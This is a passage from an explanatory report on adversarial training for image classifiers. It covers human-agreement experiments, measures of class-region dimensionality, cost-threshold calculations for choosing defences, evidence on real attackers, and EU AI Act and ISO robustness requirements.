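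−ln p₁(A | x) − ln p₂(B | x),

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two networks assign. The total is near zero only if one network is confident of A and the other is confident of B, for example "lion" and "garbage truck". The search kept the best of many random variations at each step and used no gradients, so gradient masking could not affect it.

The experiment used 1,008 pictures, selected using eight classes and six pairs of networks. Sixty people each judged 168 pictures, choosing between the two classes and saying how sure they were. Ten people judged each picture.

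| Predictor of a person's choice | Pictures | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four networks | those built to expose it | 48.6–51.3% |
| Majority of the other nine people | the same | 85.0–86.8% |
| Each of the four networks | those built with the other three | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 further robust networks, average | all | 67.3% |
| One other person, average | all | 81.3% |

Even when all ten people gave the same answer, the networks agreed with them only 45–55% of the time, so the disagreement does not come from people guessing. When the comparison also took the networks' confidence into account, the two convolutional networks showed a weak correspondence with people, and the two transformers showed no statistically significant correspondence.

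The figures near 50% are weaker evidence against the networks than they seem, because the average over the four networks has to be 50% however human-like they are. The two networks in a pair always give opposite answers, so each person agrees with exactly one of them. Reznik and colleagues correctly point out that a single network could still have done much better. In a simulation where one network's probabilities determined the human answers, that network reached 85–88%. The experiment therefore shows that none of the four is a clearly better model of human judgement than the others.

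Deliberately selected pictures can prove that a disagreement exists, but not how often it would occur in ordinary photographs. A search for pictures that one particular person gets wrong might also find strange errors, but no one can run such a search on a human brain. The results for the 17 other networks are therefore more informative, because nobody had built the pictures to expose those networks' errors. Their agreement with people still exceeded chance by only 17 points, compared with 31 points for agreement between two people. Among these networks, higher robust accuracy was not associated with better agreement.

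All 21 networks were adversarially trained, so the experiment cannot show whether adversarial training improves agreement with people. An ordinary network might have done worse on the same pictures, as the earlier results on CIFAR-10 suggest. The experiment does show that robustness to small changes is not enough to give a network human categories. The training objective covers only pictures close to the training pictures, and these generated pictures are farther away.

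### Exponential misalignment

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied images even further from ordinary photographs. They defined a network's "perceptual manifold" for a class as the set of all images that the network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. To sample from it, they started with random noise and followed the gradient until the network's confidence passed 90%.

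They measured how many dimensions these samples spread over with the participation ratio,

(Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²,

where each λᵢ is the variance of the samples along one of their main directions of variation. If three variances are equal, the ratio is 3. If they are 1, 0.1 and 0.1, it is about 1.4, because nearly all the variation lies along one direction.

| CIFAR-10 pictures | Robust accuracy of the network | Participation ratio |
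|---|---|---|
| Photographs of one class | not applicable | about 10 |
| Samples from a network with standard training | 0% | about 3,060 |
| Samples from a one-step adversarially trained network | 43.2% | 1,397 (dog) to 3,016 (frog) |
| Samples from the most robust networks | about 70% | about 250 on average |

A region can have at most 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a picture. Volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, so Salvatore and colleagues call the gap between networks and people "exponential misalignment". They argue that adversarial examples exist because a region with so many dimensions fills most of the space of possible pictures, so every picture lies close to every class.

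Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy tended to have a lower participation ratio and a greater distance from random noise to the class region. The same pattern appeared on ImageNet. Most samples looked like noise, but a few from the most robust networks, all in the classes with the lowest ratios, showed a recognisable horse, dog or deer. Even in those networks, the main directions of variation matched those of photographs hardly better than chance.

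Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks cannot become fully robust until their class regions have about as few dimensions as human concepts. They also disagree with Ilyas and colleagues, arguing that adversarial training does more than discard certain features because it shrinks the whole class region.

Networks do confidently label noise as a cat or a truck, but the measurements support the larger conclusion less well. The search stops as soon as the network is confident, which for an ordinary network takes only a very small change, so its samples are still almost the noise they started from. By the same formula, a million pictures of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, so the figure of 3,060 mostly describes the starting points. For the same reason, the participation ratio is bound to be related to the distance travelled from the noise. The human figure is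 probably too low, because it comes from photographs alone, and people also recognise cats in drawings and in very noisy pictures.

Salvatore and colleagues' own simplified model gives little reason to think that the remaining gap matters much. It treats the class region as an ellipsoid with d dimensions. In their example, the expected squared distance from a random picture to a region with few dimensions is about (3,072 − d)/6. This is 470 for d = 250 and 510 for d = 10, so reducing the number of dimensions from that of the most robust networks to that of photographs would barely increase the distance.

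The comparison of 18 networks also can't show whether a lower participation ratio causes robustness. Adversarial training makes a network need larger changes before it becomes confident, which could lower the ratio as a side effect. Nobody had trained any of these networks to reduce the ratio directly. If researchers did so without adversarial examples and robust accuracy rose, the causal explanation would be much more convincing.

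## How should adversarial training be evaluated for a given use?

Deciding whether to use adversarial training means weighing the mistakes it prevents against the mistakes it adds, on the images the system will receive. Suppose a network with standard training has 95% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, and an adversarially trained one has 87% and 55%. The adversarially trained network makes fewer mistakes overall only if attackers alter more than about 12.7% of the images. That threshold depends heavily on how harmful each kind of mistake is and how freely attackers can choose images.

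### A procedure

1. State who or what may alter the images, and how. If nobody gains from a mistake, the list should name weather, cameras and places instead of attackers.
2. Choose tests that match this statement.
3. Train a standard network of the same architecture on the same data. Also train networks with cheaper remedies, such as augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the pictures) or more data.
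4. Try several training budgets, including some far below the customary ones, and choose between them on images that are not part of the final test.
5. Fix every detail of the system, then attack it.
6. Report each score with its uncertainty.

For the first step, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, sort attackers by what they can submit:

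- Indistinguishable change: the attacker starts from an image he did not choose and may change it only in ways that a person cannot detect.
- Content-preserving change: he may change the image visibly, as long as it still shows the same thing, such as a particular person.
- Non-suspicious input: he may submit any image that a person would take for a genuine one.
- Content-constrained input: he may submit any image with the content he needs, such as an advertisement.
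- Unconstrained input: he may submit anything.

The usual ℓ∞ and ℓ2 tests come closest to an attack that changes an image in ways people can't notice. Gilmer and colleagues also consider whether the attacker or the defender moves first. A defender who already has samples of a fixed attack can train on them, but if the defender must release the network first, it has to withstand attacks designed against it.

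*A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* (Guo, Bao and colleagues, 2021) proposes 23 measures. Two are especially useful for the comparison in the third step: the share of test pictures that only the defended network gets right, and the share that only the undefended one gets right. An eight-point loss of accuracy could mean that the defence causes new errors on 8% of the pictures and corrects none, or that it causes new errors on 12% and corrects 4%. The engineer should look at the pictures with new errors, since they may all come from one class.

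In *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, Carlini explains the fifth step by comparing a weak defence to a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet. If someone breaks it, the designer can move the letters by a different number, but the attacker will adjust to the new number. Similarly, a designer who keeps adjusting a defence until the known attacks fail has learned little about whether it will withstand the next one.

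Results vary between training runs, which adds to the uncertainty from sampling error and weak attacks, so the engineer should repeat the training if possible. Results at a single budget can also mislead. Liu and colleagues mention two earlier studies that disagreed about whether transformers resist attacks better than convolutional networks, and attribute the disagreement to the studies' different budgets.

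### What to report

*Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) argues that, without adequate standards, the security of machine-learning systems depends largely on what their builders know, which is often little. With a fixed table, readers can at least see which tests are missing.

| Standard | What to report | What a good score supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
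| Clean accuracy | Average and worst class | Few mistakes on unaltered pictures like those in the test | Resistance to attack, or accuracy on other kinds of picture |
| Robust accuracy | Norm, attack, and results at several budgets | Known attacks seldom succeed within these budgets | Resistance to other changes, or to stronger attacks not yet tried |
| Attacks of other kinds | Each attack separately, marking those used in training | Resistance to these attacks | Resistance to a new kind of attack |
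| Corruption robustness | Each corruption at each severity | Reliability under these simulated conditions | Reliability in real weather, or against an attacker |
| Natural distribution shift | Accuracy on each new source, with effective and relative robustness | Reliability on similar sources | Reliability in every new place or year |
| Agreement with human judgement | Agreement with people, next to agreement between people | The network and people label these pictures alike | Accuracy, or resistance to attack |

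Every row needs the same figures for the standard network and for the remedies that need less compute. Averaging the rows would be meaningless, because a gain against attackers could cancel a loss of accuracy in fog, regardless of whether the system will ever face attackers or fog.

### When the protection is worth its cost

Let q be the share of images that attackers alter. In the opening example, the two networks make equally many mistakes when

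0.05 · (1 − q) + 1.00 · q = 0.13 · (1 − q) + 0.45 · q,

which gives q = 0.08 / 0.63 ≈ 12.7%. The calculation assumes that every attack stays within the tested budget and starts from a random image.

Mistakes rarely all cost the same. If a mistake on an attacked image costs k times as much as one on an ordinary image, the threshold is

q = C / (C + k · R),

where C is the loss of clean accuracy (here 0.08) and R is the gain in robust accuracy (here 0.55). If a successful attack is ten times as costly as an ordinary mistake, the threshold falls to 1.4%. At a hundred times it is 0.15%. If ordinary mistakes are ten times as costly as successful attacks, it rises to 59%.

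An attacker who can choose between images is harder to stop. Suppose he has n images that would serve his purpose equally well, tries the attack on each using his own copy of the network, and submits one that works. If each attack fails independently with probability 0.55, they all fail with probability 0.55ⁿ.

| Pictures to choose from | Chance that the adversarially trained network withstands all attacks | Threshold, equal costs |
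|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 12.7% |
| 2 | 30% | 20.9% |
| 3 | 17% | 32.5% |
| 5 | 5% | 61.4% |

An attacker with an unlimited supply of pictures always succeeds, and the adversarially trained network is then worse at every value of q below 100%. Being able to choose among pictures also helps attackers who don't compute any changes to them. In the "test set attack" described by Gilmer and colleagues, an attacker submits unaltered pictures until the network gets one wrong. This takes an average of 20 attempts against the standard network and fewer than eight against the adversarially trained one.

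A network trained with a smaller training budget may be a better compromise than either of the other two. The middle row below shows an invented example that loses less clean accuracy, tested against the same attack as the others.

| Training | Clean | Robust | Fewest mistakes when the attacked share is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95% | 0% | below 7% |
| Adversarial, smaller budget | 92% | 40% | 7% to 25% |
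| Adversarial, full budget | 87% | 55% | above 25% |

Not every compromise is useful. If the middle network scored 90% on clean images and 20% on attacked ones, then whatever share of images was attacked, one of the other two networks would make fewer mistakes.

The threshold is only as reliable as the robust accuracy used to calculate it. If a better attack lowered the 55% to 40%, the threshold would rise from 12.7% to 16.7%. A later attack caused a much larger drop for the defence in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) trained an ImageNet network to give similar scores to a picture and its attacked version, and reported 27.9% accuracy under targeted attacks, compared with 0.7% for standard training. Gilmer and colleagues reproduced a plot by Kannan and colleagues in which the defence was worthwhile if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time, which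 implies a loss of about two points of clean accuracy. *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, 2018) then reduced the 27.9% to 0.6% with a stronger targeted attack. At 0.6%, the threshold would be about 78% even if the undefended network scored zero.

### Do real attackers make small changes?

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service that someone would want to attack and where the attacker would need an indistinguishable change. They found no compelling example. They also went through the examples that other researchers had used to justify defences against small changes, and in most of them the attacker had an easier option:

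- Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over or put a bag over it. Signs also blow down in the wind, so a car has to cope with missing signs anyway.
- A driver who wants to avoid camera fines can use a spray that makes the number plate unreadable in photographs. This also works if a person checks the pictures.
- Someone impersonating an authorised person at a guarded entrance would do better with a good disguise, which might fool the guard too, than with glasses that fool only the software.

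They conclude that defences against small changes to an image have a weak security justification, and that anything that lowers accuracy on unaltered images should be presumed to make a system less secure unless evidence shows otherwise.

Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, partly disagreed. He argued in a separate subsection that an attacker cares less about the number of errors than about whether they can be found easily, repeated and used against many networks. The fast gradient sign method produces only one altered version of each picture, a tiny fraction of what the budget allows, yet it fools most undefended networks. He also thought it too optimistic to assume that attackers are never present and too pessimistic to assume that they always are. His argument is a good reason to test against attackers, but it does not show that they will stay within an ℓ∞ budget. Kannan and colleagues,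 including Goodfellow, conceded that realistic attackers would probably do something else.

Another reply, from Carlini and colleagues, is that a network that can't resist small changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic threats. The usual test, which allows only small changes, is therefore useful for rejecting networks, but a network that passes may still be easy to fool. Gilmer and colleagues showed this with the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had broken within its ℓ∞ budget. When they changed only background pixels, by as much as they liked, its accuracy fell to 0%, although the digits were still easy to read. Drawing a random line across the picture also fooled the network, after a median of six attempts and without any knowledge of how it worked.

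Evidence about real attackers mostly supports Gilmer and colleagues. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched a public database of AI incidents and found none caused by adversarial examples. They then studied about 9,000 web pages from July 2022 for which a security company's phishing detector had given uncertain results. Most were unlike anything in the detector's training data. They examined some of the others more closely and found tricks that had been known for decades. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the first- and third-place teams relied only on their knowledge of the field and needed 320 and 608 queries, respectively.

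Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they cannot prove that attackers never use gradients. They looked only at web pages where the detector was uncertain, so they could have missed successful gradient attacks, which can leave a detector confidently wrong. Their findings about web pages also may not apply to photographs. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of such attacks, but it covers systems that detect intrusions into computer networks. A survey of practitioners, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), found attacks on machine learning less common than other security incidents, though it still recommends monitoring for them.

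Subtlety can help an attacker somewhat. A phishing page altered to evade a detector, for example, must also deceive its victim. Apruzzese, Conti and Wang ran two studies with 470 people to see how users perceive such pages. But the victim has no original to compare the page with, so it only has to look genuine. On present evidence, testing small-norm robustness is reasonable for systems whose attackers can edit image files, but it is rarely the most important test.

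### An upload filter

A website might use a classifier to block forbidden pictures. Some attackers want to upload a compromising photograph of one particular person, so their changes must preserve its content. Others want to upload anything objectionable and can choose from thousands of pictures. Neither group needs to hide the changes. Viewers of pirated films and sports, for example, already put up with odd cropping and added borders.

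The main tests should therefore use visible changes such as crops, borders, rotations, overlaid text and photographs of a screen. The engineer should leave some kinds of change out of training so that the tests show how the filter handles new ones, and should also measure how often an attacker succeeds within a limited number of attempts. AutoAttack is also worth running, because an attacker might obtain the network or train a similar one. The engineer should report clean accuracy as two figures, one for forbidden pictures that the filter lets through and one for innocent pictures that it blocks.

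Suppose the site receives a million pictures a day and attackers have altered one in a thousand. With the accuracies from the opening example, the adversarially trained network would stop 550 of the 1,000 attacks but make about 80,000 more mistakes on ordinary pictures. To justify using this network, a successful attack would have to do about 145 times as much harm as a mistake on an ordinary picture.

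The trade-off looks better if the network classifies only suspicious uploads. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection as a series of layers. The early layers block mass attempts, and few cases reach the deep-learning layer at the end. If earlier layers picked out 4,000 uploads that included 800 of the attacks, attacks would make up 20% of what the network classifies. The adversarially trained network would then stop 440 attacks and add 256 mistakes, provided it was as accurate on these uploads as on others.

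The site also has defences outside the network, such as banning accounts after a failed attempt and letting users report pictures. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) recommends treating a system's security and its model's robustness as separate matters. For this filter, limiting the number of attempts could protect the site more than a gain of several points in robust accuracy, because it also stops attackers who try one picture after another.

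### A camera in bad weather

A roadside camera that counts vehicles has no obvious attacker, so robust accuracy should not affect the choice of network. The choice should depend on accuracy in each kind of weather, weighted by how often that weather occurs.

In Ford and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, adversarial training lowered accuracy by about eight points on unaltered pictures and 18 in fog, but raised it by 23.5 on pictures made grainy by shot noise. If 70% of the camera's pictures were clear, 20% grainy and 10% foggy, overall accuracy would fall by roughly 2.7 points. With 60% clear and 30% grainy, it would rise by about half a point. But training on random noise, which takes less computation, did better still on the grainy pictures and about as well in fog, so it would probably be the better choice even with the grainier mix. AugMix is a sensible baseline, and a very small adversarial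 budget is worth trying only as an addition to it.

The test should include weather worse than the engineer expects. In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) trained small convolutional networks on clean and slightly noisy MNIST digits, then tested them with stronger noise. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.32, the best networks trained with the CAD method averaged 94.1% accuracy, slightly above the 93.2% for Mixup. At 0.40, CAD fell to 78.7%, while Mixup fell only to 84.1%. On CIFAR-10 pictures altered to look like low-light photographs, the networks that did best at one severity also did worse than others at higher severities. Simulated weather is only a substitute for real weather, so the final comparison should use labelled pictures from the camera itself, taken over a full year if possible.

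### Legal requirements and standards

The EU AI Act's *Article 15* requires high-risk AI systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. According to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the instructions for use must also declare the system's accuracy and the measures used. The article treats resilience to errors and faults separately from resistance to attack. Its fifth paragraph, which the law firm activeMind.legal reprints, lists adversarial examples among the threats that providers must address "where appropriate".

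Article 15 of the EU AI Act does not specify a required robust accuracy, norm or budget. It requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Nolte and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find shortcomings in these provisions and try to connect their legal terms with those of machine-learning research. In the meantime, a provider needs to explain why its tests suit the intended use. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* checklist includes documented error rates and limits, and reports of robustness tests under difficult conditions.

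These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in law enforcement and critical infrastructure. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery, they apply from 2 August 2028. Whether the upload filter or the camera would count as high-risk depends on its exact use.

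NIST's 2025 taxonomy of adversarial machine learning is voluntary guidance. It provides shared names for attackers' goals, knowledge and capabilities, so it is useful for the first step of the procedure. It lists adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification as the main defences against adversarial examples, and warns that they have drawbacks, including lower accuracy on ordinary inputs.

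The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers how to assess the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods. Part 2, from 2023, covers formal methods, in which the assessor tries to prove that a network's output stays acceptable over a whole range of inputs. Both parts leave the user to decide how much robustness is required.
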